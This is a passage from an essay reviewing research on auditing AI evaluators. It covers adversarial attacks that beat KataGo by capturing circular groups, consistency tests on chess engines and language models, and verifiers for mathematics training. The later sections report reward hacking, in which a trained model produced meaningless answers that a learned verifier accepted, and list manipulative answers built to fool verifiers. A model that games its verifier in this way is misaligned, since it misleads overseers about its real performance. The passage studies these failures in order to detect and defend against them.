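But the rule caused a new mistake. In a seki, two groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so neither player should play there. In one such position, KataGo normally passed and won by 8.5 points. With the rule, it had to play in the seki, and White could then win by 25.5 points. The algorithm determines exactly which groups are safe, but that isn't enough to decide when to pass.

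### Circular groups

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the version with this rule. This adversary won by a different method, which also worked against KataGo without the rule. It builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

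This adversary won almost every game against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to be far stronger than any human player. It still won most games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. Yet a novice on the research team beat the adversary, and it ranked among beginners on a public server. A Go expert on the team learned its method from the game records and used it to beat several leading programs without a computer's help.

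The positions where KataGo lost its last chance can be used to test whether deeper search reliably identifies the correct move. The expert picked ten of them from games in which KataGo had used 1,600 visits per move. KataGo found a correct move in two of the ten with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000. In five positions from games against a stronger version of KataGo, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

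This comparison treated the expert as the authority. It is reasonable to trust him over the search because, in a sample of games, the capture was on average only six to eight moves away, depending on how much KataGo had searched. A person can follow a line of that length to the capture, where the rules determine who was right.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, offers an explanation in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In KataGo's network, each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. A natural way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own to the total it receives from one neighbour and pass the result to the next. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can go round more than once, so the network might count five liberties twice and treat the group as if it had ten. The ordinary definition counts each adjacent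 empty point once, whatever the group's shape.

In Wu's tests, the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring and kept the other relevant features of the position. He estimates that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training would rarely reward a more complicated count. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right, but nobody has found the faulty count inside the network.

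### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with circular groups. The original adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved network, and the adversary won nearly half of its games, again by capturing a circular group.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three kinds of repair. The first was the KataGo developers' own. A retrained adversary won about two thirds of its games against the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023. The developers added positions from those games to KataGo's training, but another adversary, which favoured larger rings, won more than half of its games against a network from May 2024.

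The team also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary got KataGo to give away two stones in a place where it then needed to capture one back, but the recapture was illegal because it would have repeated an earlier board position. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. It made the mistake less often with more search.

The second repair took nine rounds. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final network beat all the earlier adversaries in most games, but the ninth adversary still won about four games in ten when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the final network, won four games in five at 512 visits. It won very few at 4,096 visits, so the repair did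 give some protection.

The third repair replaced the network with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If passing information between neighbours were the whole cause, this should have helped. Even with a great deal of search, the transformer still lost most of its games to an adversary that captured rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that reason as it does. Part of Wu's explanation still holds, because training that rarely includes large rings also puts little pressure on a transformer to learn how to judge them.

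These tests show how narrowly a network can learn from corrections. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them. Human players find them all about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to defend against some of them still lost to others. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how vulnerable later versions are.

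### Cases that are easy for the rule and hard for the network

An ordinary count of liberties is always right, so if it is the reference rule, a large ring is as simple as any other group. The ring was hard for KataGo, even though KataGo could evaluate much subtler positions better than any person.

Which cases are difficult therefore depends on the evaluator. KataGo's defeats show that a stronger evaluator can be wrong where a weaker one is right. The audit argument is appealing partly because it suggests a single scale of difficulty, on which the rule handles the easiest cases and the network handles those and many harder ones. On such a scale, a rule that a beginner can apply should never expose an error in a network that plays better than every human.

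This restores part of the case for auditing with written rules. Premise 2, that the network agrees with the rule on the chosen cases, is worth testing because it can fail even for a superhuman network. In the earlier calculation, simple cases were weak evidence because reliable and unreliable networks agreed with the rule at nearly the same rate. On large rings those rates can be far apart, so a few positions may reveal the fault. A rule that is exact about the question also needs no separate adjudicator.

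The defeats do not support premise 4. A network that judged every ring correctly could still give away two stones or misjudge a position that no written rule can settle. The repaired networks did not even generalise reliably from one ring to another.

The auditor also has to find the revealing cases. Wu estimates that 1,000 ordinary games would contain, on average, fewer than one large ring in real danger. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited this weakness. The second adversary needed about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. Once people knew about the rings, they could test for them by hand.

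A low average error rate does not protect against an opponent who looks for the exceptions. Leela's rate of one mistake in 29,000 positions counts every endgame position equally. An opponent who could steer the game towards the 714 positions Leela got wrong would reach them far more often, and the tablebase studies did not test how easy that would be.

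## Checking single properties instead of whole scores

Counting liberties isn't enough to determine who is winning a game of Go, but it exactly measures the one property that KataGo got wrong in large rings. Auditors can use other crude rules in the same way. Even if a rule can't score a hard position, it may exclude certain scores, or certain combinations of scores for two related positions.

### Links between two scores

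An auditor can mirror any chess position, however difficult, by flipping the board so that the first rank becomes the eighth, changing the colour of every piece, exchanging the castling rights and giving the move to the other player. White then has exactly the chances that Black had before. If *V* is the true value from White's point of view, *s* the original position and *s̄* the mirrored one, then *V*(*s̄*) = −*V*(*s*). The auditor can test an evaluator against this equation without knowing either value.

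Software testers call such a link a metamorphic relation, and they use it to get around the test-oracle problem, the lack of a way to tell whether a single output is right. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, credits the method to Chen. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give a general form. If some inputs satisfy a condition *P*, then the true answers must satisfy a condition *Q*, and the test is whether the evaluator *f* satisfies it too:

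$$P(x_1,x_2,\dots)\;\Rightarrow\;Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\dots\big).$$

When two scores *y*₁ and *y*₂ should both equal an unknown true value *v*, the size of the gap between them also limits how accurate they can be. Since

$$|y_1-v|+|y_2-v|\ge|y_1-y_2|,$$

at least one of the two errors is half the gap or more. Scores of 0.6 and −0.1 for equivalent positions mean that one of them is off by at least 0.35, though the auditor can't tell which, and both may be wrong.

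Forced moves provide another relation. Suppose White has a king on f7 and a rook on b1, Black has only a king on h8, and it is Black's turn. Black's only legal move is to h7, and White then checkmates by moving the rook to h1. Because Black has no choice, the position before the move has the same value as the position after it. This holds for any position with only one legal move, including those that nobody can evaluate.

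Some relations look just as safe but are false, such as the relation that an extra piece can't hurt the side that receives it. If White also has a bishop on c2 in this position, the bishop attacks h7, leaving Black with no legal move but not in check. This is stalemate, so the extra bishop turns a win into a draw. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, by Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, includes a similar relation, that replacing a rook or bishop with a queen can only improve a side's evaluation because the queen has more moves. Replacing the rook on b1 with a queen also produces stalemate, since the queen attacks h7 along the diagonal. An evaluator that scored both positions correctly would fail the test.

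An auditor therefore has to prove a relation, or at least search for exceptions, before treating a violation as an error. An exact relation holds on hard cases as well as simple ones, so the auditor can apply it beyond the positions that a piece count can settle and still meet the first premise of the audit argument, that the rule is right where the auditor applies it.

### Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish

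Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero on four relations. The first two are the colour swap and the forced move. The third uses positions without pawns or castling rights, where rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing. The fourth is that a position should keep roughly the same score after the engine plays its own recommended move. They used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games for every relation except the third, for which they generated 200,000 positions with eight pieces. Leela searched 400 positions for each evaluation and gave scores from −1 to 1. The table shows the share of cases in which the scores of the two related positions differed by more than the stated amount.

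| Relation | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Colours swapped | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The first row is high partly because the researchers compared each position with seven rotated or reflected versions and kept the largest difference. Still, in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%), Leela's scores for the same position differed by at least a quarter of the whole scale. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed a mating attack.

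Violations became rarer when Leela searched more positions, but they did not disappear. For recommended moves, differences above 0.25 occurred in 11.2% of tested positions when Leela did not look ahead, in 0.2% when it searched 400 positions, and in 0.03% when it searched 3,200. Fluri and colleagues found violations more often by looking for them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the positions with the largest differences, then combines and alters them. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, random sampling found differences above 0.5 in 0.05% of positions, and the algorithm found them in 0.2% to 0.5%.

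They also ran the tests on Stockfish 15.1, once with NNUE and once with the classical formula. To make the two versions about equally strong, they had to let the classical one search 4.1 million positions and the NNUE one only 81,000. They then repeated the classical test with 81,000. These are the shares of differences above 0.25:

| Relation | NNUE, 81,000 | Classical, 81,000 | Classical, 4.1 million |
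|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 3.6% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Recommended move played | 5.1% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Forced move played | 2.8% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Colours swapped | 4.7% | 4.5% | 1.4% |

The middle column suggests that most of the written formula's advantage in consistency over the network came from the longer search. An auditor who saw only the first and last columns might conclude that the formula itself was more consistent. The percentages can't be compared with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a certain win or loss much more readily, which inflates the differences.

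### Errors that come from the search

A formula made of differences between the two sides, like Shannon's, satisfies the colour-swap relation exactly. Shannon's formula gives +0.8 for the position in his example calculation and −0.8 for the colour-swapped version. If an engine with such a formula violates the relation, the cause must be elsewhere in the engine.

Martin and colleagues looked for that cause in 2025. They first repeated an earlier experiment in which Stockfish 15 searched 10 half-moves deep, on positions that included random ones, endgames and checkmate problems. About 10% of the positions failed even a loose test, because swapping the colours changed the score by more than one pawn and by more than half of the two scores' combined size. Violations became much rarer when they used positions from real games and searched 20 half-moves deep.

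The researchers also tracked how the scores of single positions changed with search depth. In one position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, Stockfish gave White +0.66 at depth 20, but after the colour swap it put the same side 2.17 ahead. The two scores had been close at depths 12 to 19. They differed again at depths 22 and 24, then stayed close from 25 to 30. In a sample of 200 realistic positions, they always found a depth beyond which the violations stopped.

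The main cause was the order in which Stockfish considers moves. Flipping the board changes that order, which can change the branches that the engine skips through alpha-beta pruning and other shortcuts. Martin and colleagues altered the program so that it listed moves in matching order for the original and flipped positions. At depth 10, this removed the difference in 95% of the random positions that had one and in 64% of those from real games. At depth 20, it removed the difference in only about 10% of the random positions with a difference and about 5% of those from real games, although around half of the differences shrank to less than 0.4 pawns.

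The developers call the behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because enforcing a consistent order would slow the engine down without making it play better. That is reasonable for a developer, but +0.66 and +2.17 can't both be right, and a user who relied on either score at depth 20 would have been misled about one version of the position. The experiment also shows that a violation may come from the search rather than the network. An auditor who wants to test only the network can avoid this problem by comparing static scores, which involve no search.

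### Stones that make no difference

A less exact relation holds in Go, where a stone placed deep inside secure territory late in the game usually changes nothing. Even a weak player can see this. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for positions in which one or two such stones would cause a Go program to make a mistake.

To identify meaningless stones automatically, they used the strongest program available to them, KataGo with 800 simulations per move, as an examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if adding it changed the examiner's estimated chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing. They then searched for cases where the program under test judged the original position correctly and the altered one badly. The search covered 99 games, with about 600,000 altered positions in each.

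In 94% of games, the researchers found a position where adding at most two stones made the estimate from KataGo's network, without search, wrong by at least 70 percentage points. In 82%, they found one where the added stones made the network choose a move that lowered its chance of winning by at least that much. Search helped KataGo here too. The researchers also tested it with 50 simulations per move on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They could still make its estimate wrong by at least 50 points in 11 games, and make it choose a correspondingly bad move in 13. In one example, two extra stones led KataGo to rescue four of its own stones instead of capturing a much larger group.

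The examiner is a weak point in this design because its network came from the same program as the one under test and could share its errors. Lan and colleagues reduced this risk by making the examiner also evaluate the move it had chosen in the original position. They then showed 100 randomly chosen examples to three amateur players. The players quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the rest after longer thought and discussion. The players recognised all the bad moves the networks had chosen without search, but only 70% of those chosen with search. As programs get stronger, their remaining mistakes may become harder for people to confirm.

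The researchers noticed that the networks relied heavily on the most recent move, which is part of their input, so an extra stone drew their focus to the wrong part of the board. Averaging the network's move probabilities over two orders of the same moves lowered the success rate of one-stone attacks on KataGo's choice of move from 84% to 58%, and of two-stone attacks from 100% to 89%.

The type of game also mattered. The team had KataGo play a smaller version of itself that used only five simulations per move. In these 20 games, no single extra stone could make the full network choose a move that lost 70 points. Such games are probably decided early, and in a decided position almost any move keeps the result. An auditor who tests relations mainly on lopsided games will therefore find few violations.

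### Forecasts, bail decisions and chess by language model

Relations are also useful when nobody can know the truth yet. For example, if a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening, it should give a 30% chance of the event not happening. Fluri and colleagues tested whether forecasts from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023, satisfied four relations. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

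| Relation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording the question changes nothing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and totals move in one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explains only a small part of the strong violations. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times, the rate of strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%.

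The last row is less alarming than it looks because its test is stricter. Bayes' rule requires *P*(*A*|*B*)*P*(*B*) to equal *P*(*B*|*A*)*P*(*A*), and the researchers measured violations by the square root of the difference between the two products. A difference of 0.04 therefore reaches the threshold, whereas the first two relations require a difference of 0.2 in the probabilities themselves. GPT-4's lack of progress in that row is still informative because the same threshold applied to both models.

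In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants, based on short summaries of their records. Nobody can be certain which decisions were right, but a worse record should not turn a refusal into an approval. A worse record did this for 78 of the defendants, or 5%.

Newer models fail such tests too. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score chess positions in centipawns. They tested 500 pairs of positions for each relation and counted a pair as consistent if its scores were within 300 centipawns of each other, about the value of a bishop. Five of the six models answered without a reasoning phase, so the results do not show how well such models can do when they reason first.

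All the models did badly when a pawnless board was turned by 180 degrees, with only 1.6% to 10.6% of pairs consistent. Many answers contained no score, only a claim that the turned position was illegal. In 818 answers, the reason given was that one side had more than one king, although every position had one king on each side. The models received the board as a line of text, and turning the board reverses the order of the pieces in that line. The first mistake was thus often in reading the position, before any evaluation. Some positions also lost castling rights when turned, which made them only approximately equivalent to the originals, but this can't explain the false claims about extra kings.

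The other relations gave better results. Hu and colleagues swapped the colours, reflected the board from left to right, and replaced the line of text with a description in ordinary sentences. Among the pairs that received two ordinary scores, between 13.0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 40.9% (Grok 4.1 Fast) differed by more than 300 centipawns. Even allowing for some reflected positions being only approximately equivalent, at least one score in each of these pairs must be off by about a pawn or more. At least roughly 6% to 20% of the scores therefore have errors this large. This calculation doesn't rely on a chess engine for the correct scores.

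The average differences left out any pair in which the model declared a position illegal or claimed a forced checkmate, so they could miss many failures. On turned boards, DeepSeek gave two ordinary scores for only 32 of the 500 pairs, and its mean difference of 997 centipawns covered only those. GPT-5.1 gave two ordinary scores for 366 pairs, so its mean difference of 2,531 centipawns included most of its failures. The averages alone therefore make DeepSeek look far more consistent. An auditor who reports average consistency should also report how many pairs the average includes.

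### Properties of a single output

Some properties can be checked from a single output. Hu and colleagues gave the models 500 impossible chess positions, such as boards with two white kings, and told them to return no score. They did so in 44.2% to 96.0% of cases. A short program that encodes the rules of chess can make this check without evaluating who is winning.

In chemistry, docking programs predict how a small molecule, such as a drug, sits in a protein. The predicted arrangement of the molecule's atoms is called a pose. Finding the right pose is difficult, but some wrong ones are easy to recognise because, for example, two atoms occupy the same space or a chemical bond has an implausible length. *PoseBusters* (2023) introduced a free software package that checks poses for such errors, and reported that AI-based docking methods failed to generate physically valid poses or to generalise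 to novel protein sequences.

Such tests can catch errors that an average distance hides. If a program places 29 of a molecule's 30 atoms perfectly, the average error is small even if the last atom overlaps another. However, a pose can be physically possible and still completely wrong. For example, moving a whole molecule out of the protein and into empty space leaves all its bond lengths intact.

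### Evaluators that are consistently wrong

Satisfying a relation is equally weak evidence that a score is right. An evaluator that gave 0 to every chess position would satisfy all four of Fluri and colleagues' relations. A plain piece count satisfies the colour swap and every rotation, yet it gives one side a nine-point lead halfway through an exchange of queens. An exact relation never rejects a correct evaluator but can accept a wrong one, so in Barr and colleagues' terms it is a complete oracle but not a sound one.

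Real models can also be consistent but inaccurate. Among the six models Hu and colleagues tested, Kimi K2 Turbo changed its scores least when the board was reflected, by 95 centipawns on average. Its scores for the original positions in the same set differed from Stockfish's by an average of 396 centipawns. Stockfish's search was shallow and its scores can be wrong, but most of Kimi's disagreement with it was probably the same for a position and its reflection. Similarly, KataGo could misjudge a ring of stones equally in every orientation and still pass a rotation test.

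Developers can even guarantee that an evaluator passes. Let *f* be any evaluator that scores positions from White's point of view, and define

$$g(s)=\tfrac12\big[f(s)-f(\bar s)\big].$$

Swapping the colours turns *g*(*s*) into −*g*(*s*), so *g* satisfies the relation in every position. If *f*'s errors on the two versions are independent and equally large, averaging also reduces the typical error by about 29%. But an error that *f* makes on both versions remains in full, and the colour-swap test can no longer detect any errors in *g*.

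Improving a model on one relation also may not improve it on others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question before answering. Strong violations of the relation between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The last two rates fell instead under a setting that made the model's answers more random, so the changes may be due to chance. Neither result suggests that the model had become more consistent in general. Relations that developers have used to improve a model are therefore poor tests of it, and an auditor needs some that the developers have not seen.

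## Written checkers and learned judges for language models

A verifier used in training has the same weakness as a relation used in training, because the model adapts to it. The clearest case is mathematics, where developers have a language model write several answers to each problem, let a verifier mark them, and adjust the model to make accepted answers more likely. Researchers can test written and learned verifiers on the same answers.

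### How a verifier marks an answer

A written verifier extracts the final answer, which the model has to put in a marked box. It then normalises the answer, for example by removing spaces and writing fractions in one standard way, and compares the result with an answer key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0. The simplest verifiers compare strings. Better ones parse the formulas and test whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5.

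Correct answers can still fail. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, give the example of two acute angles with sin α = √5/5 and sin(α − β) = −√10/10, where the task is to find β. Since β = α − (α − β),

$$\sin\beta=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{3}{\sqrt{10}}+\frac{2}{\sqrt5}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2},$$

so β is 45°, or π/4 in radians. The key gave π/4 and the model answered 45°. A string rule finds different characters and gives 0. Calculating the values doesn't help if the program drops the degree sign, because π/4 is about 0.785. The rule needs an extra line that converts degrees to radians, and others for hours and minutes, intervals and inequalities, and any other pair of notations that might occur.

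A learned verifier is a language model that checks an answer against the answer key, sometimes with the question also provided. Generative verifiers write out their reasoning before the verdict, while discriminative ones give only the verdict. In one case, a generative verifier accepted an answer of 45° after converting it to radians by multiplying by π/180.

### Correct answers that written verifiers reject

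Huang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and gathered 8,000 answers from four models. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether each answer matched the key. Two people checked 1,000 verdicts, including some on science questions, and agreed closely with GPT-4o, with a kappa (a measure of agreement that discounts chance) of 0.93.

Two figures describe a verifier's errors. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts. On mathematics, the precision of three widely used written verifiers was about 99% or higher. Their recall was lower and varied more. These are the figures for answers from the strongest of the four models, with a fifth collection of science and finance questions added:

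| Written verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (compares strings) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math (parses formulas) | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face (parses formulas) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The average recall of 86% that Huang and colleagues give in their summary is for the string-based program alone. The other two programs average 92% to 93% on the four mathematics collections.

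Recall also fell as the answering model got stronger. The Hugging Face program accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and considerably more from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the complex problems whose answers the program misjudges. A weak model's correct answers are mostly to problems with simple answers, such as a single whole number, which any string-matching rule can mark. An auditor who tested the program on a weak model's answers would therefore overestimate its recall on a strong model's.

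In Barr and colleagues' terms, these programs are nearly sound, since almost everything they accept is correct, but incomplete, so a rejection is much less reliable than an acceptance. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this on more than 250,000 problems, with four answers to each from a DeepSeek model. Another written program, Prime Verifier, rejected 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two language models both judged 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, to be correct, and a manual check of 200 found one mistake. This is a share of the rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes the 38% as a share of all answers. Wrongly rejected answers make up about 9% of the roughly one million answers. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and notation.

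Such rejections do more than waste correct answers. A common training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose three of eight answers are correct. If the verifier marks all eight accurately, each correct answer gets $A=+1.29$. If it rejects two of the correct answers, those two get −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so training makes them less likely. If it rejects all three, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. At an early stage of Xu and colleagues' training runs, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to 50% of the problems, while the language models that checked its verdicts rejected every answer to only 35%.

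### Combining the two

Learned verifiers can recognise many of the correct answers that a written program misses. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest of the four mathematics collections for the written programs, the published model General-Verifier had a recall of 96%, compared with 88% for the Hugging Face program. Their precision was almost the same. But a small DeepSeek model without special training had a recall of only 72% on the same collection, partly because it reasoned too long about simple cases.

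Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two. The written program marks every answer first, and the learned verifier checks only the answers it rejects. If the program's recall is $R$ and the learned verifier's recall on the remaining correct answers is $m$, the combined recall is $R+(1-R)m$. On DeepscaleR, the program accepts 93.5% of correct answers and the small DeepSeek model accepts half of the rest, which gives 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.5 ≈ 0.968. The measured recall was also 96.8%, and precision fell only from 99.5% to 98.6%.

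They then trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different verifiers. The figures are the percentages of test problems solved by the best version from each run. The first two rows show averages across six mathematics tests, and the last row shows results on a science test.

| Training problems | Before training | Written verifier | Written plus learned | Written plus fine-tuned learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
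| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The learned verifier in the fourth column is the small DeepSeek model for DeepscaleR and General-Verifier for the other two. On DeepscaleR, the 2.3-point gain required 25.7% more training time. Training longer with the written program alone did not produce the same gain. The gain was largest on science questions, where the program missed more than half of the correct answers.

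TinyV uses the same arrangement with a small model that Xu and colleagues trained on about 159,000 examples to answer only "True" or "False". Training with it took 6% more computation and raised the average score on four tests from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for another. Most of the first model's gain came from a test that the group had assembled from problems with hard-to-check answers, where its score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. Those three tests may understate the improvement because Prime Verifier marked them and could again have rejected correct answers. The group had also chosen training problems on which Prime Verifier was known to make such errors, so training on ordinary collections of problems would probably produce smaller gains.

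### What training did to the more accurate verifier

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small DeepSeek model on about 20,000 examples of correct marking. On answers that the written program had rejected, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the fine-tuned model gave worse results than the original when used in training (last column of the table), and on two of the three collections it did worse than the written program alone.

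To find out why, they had GPT-4o mark answers to 1,000 training problems at regular intervals. The verifier's rewards and GPT-4o's stayed close for about 450 steps on DeepscaleR. Then the verifier's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the trained model's test scores collapsed. The model had learned to give certain answers that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science questions. The table understates the collapse because it lists the best version from each run.

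The written program rejected these empty answers, but the combined design sends all rejected answers to the learned verifier and accepts any that the verifier approves. The combination is therefore as vulnerable to empty answers as the learned verifier alone.

Huang and colleagues then tested many verifiers with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer to 471 problems. The table below compares four of the verifiers. Precision and recall are again for answers that the written program had rejected, and the fourth column gives the most successful of six representative kinds of answer.

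| Learned verifier | Precision | Recall | Highest success rate of a trick | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small DeepSeek model | 68% | 49% | 25.5% | No |
| Same model, fine-tuned | 73% | 62% | 35.0% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 28.5% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 1.1% | No |

xVerify, the only discriminative verifier of the four, was by far the hardest to fool. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that a verifier that writes out its reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. Size helped but did not solve the problem. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 1.2% of the bad answers on average, and a mathematics model of the same size accepted 12%.

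Two verifiers in the table failed these tests but were not exploited during training. Huang and colleagues think the model they were training was too weak to find the small DeepSeek model's faults. If so, a verifier can be safe for training one model but fail with a stronger one.

Similar failures occurred in games. Written verifiers are good enough for short numerical answers but not for complicated ones, just as Stockfish's piece count was good enough in lopsided positions but not in balanced ones or fortresses. KataGo beat every human player but lost to an opponent trained to find its mistakes. Training rewards Qwen2.5-7B for whatever its verifier accepts, so training selects overrated answers just as a search selects overrated moves, even though nobody told the model to attack the verifier. Testing on a fixed set of a weak model's ordinary answers would reveal neither problem, because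 the set contains few complicated correct answers and hardly any meaningless ones.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors published up to September 2026. They start from a simple model in which a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$. The average reward is then $1-\rho^-$ for a correct answer and $\rho^+$ for a wrong one. The difference,

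$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-,$$

determines how strongly training favours correct answers. In one study they cite, a written verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so $J$ was about 0.90. A language model on the same test rejected 16.2% and accepted 33.6%, which gives 0.50.

Random errors mostly just slow training as long as $J$ is positive. In another study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the problems, which lowered $J$ to 0.2. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. However, a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

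The formula no longer holds when a model can cause the errors itself, because $\rho^+$ then rises during training. In a controlled experiment with arithmetic problems, the success rate fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier also rewarded any answer containing a certain word. Such an error can be very rare at first and still matter, because the model only needs to produce the word sometimes and gain from doing so. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

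Whether a verifier is written or learned does not determine whether it is strict or lenient. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but written tests for computer code often accept faulty programs. In one audit, repeated attempts produced a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests in 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of programming problems. A verifier's settings also affect how strict it is. Four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all of them exactly equivalent to the key.

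Accuracy on a fixed set predicted training results only roughly. Judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before training, and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Beyond that, gains were small. xVerify, for example, was far more accurate than the Hugging Face program but improved training results by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring errors on the trained model's own answers at the start and end of training. The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and only seven tested a defence against exploitable errors during training.

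### Answers that no rule can mark

A request for advice or a summary has no answer key. Developers can instead write a list of criteria, or rubric, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. People can read the criteria, but the judging is still learned. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge graded medical answers during training, and the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but for 78.4% of the requests, judges who did not use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers. The rubric had evidently left out much of what made an answer good, which a better judge could not correct.

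The other common option is a reward model. People compare two answers to the same request, and training adjusts the model until it usually gives the preferred answer a higher score. As Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, set out, the probability that people prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is modelled as

$$P(y^+\succ y^-)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r^+-r^-)}},$$

where $r^+$ and $r^-$ are the two scores. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The data contain only people's choices, without their reasons, so the model may learn to reward anything that tends to accompany a preferred answer.

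Simple rules can measure features of an answer, though no written rule can determine which answer deserves the higher score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five features of style. It counts characters to measure length and line breaks to measure the number of paragraphs. An auditor can compute such a feature for thousands of answers and compare it with the reward model's scores. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation between length and score for four reward models ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 on the test set RewardBench 2. A correction meant to remove the influence of length lowered none of the four correlations and clearly raised one, from 0.37 to 0.44.

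### Why correlation with a feature does not show bias

If longer answers tend to be better, even a perfect reward model's scores should correlate positively with length. For example, a full explanation of a medical test is longer than a refusal to explain it, so the correlation does not show whether the model rewards the explanation or the number of characters.

A reward model can also acquire a real preference for length from people who have none. Suppose people care only about quality, and that quality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$. The model cannot observe quality directly, only a noisy version of it with an error variance of $s^2$. If it predicts people's ratings with a weighted sum of this noisy measure and length, the best weight for length is

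$$w_L=\frac{\rho s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}.$$

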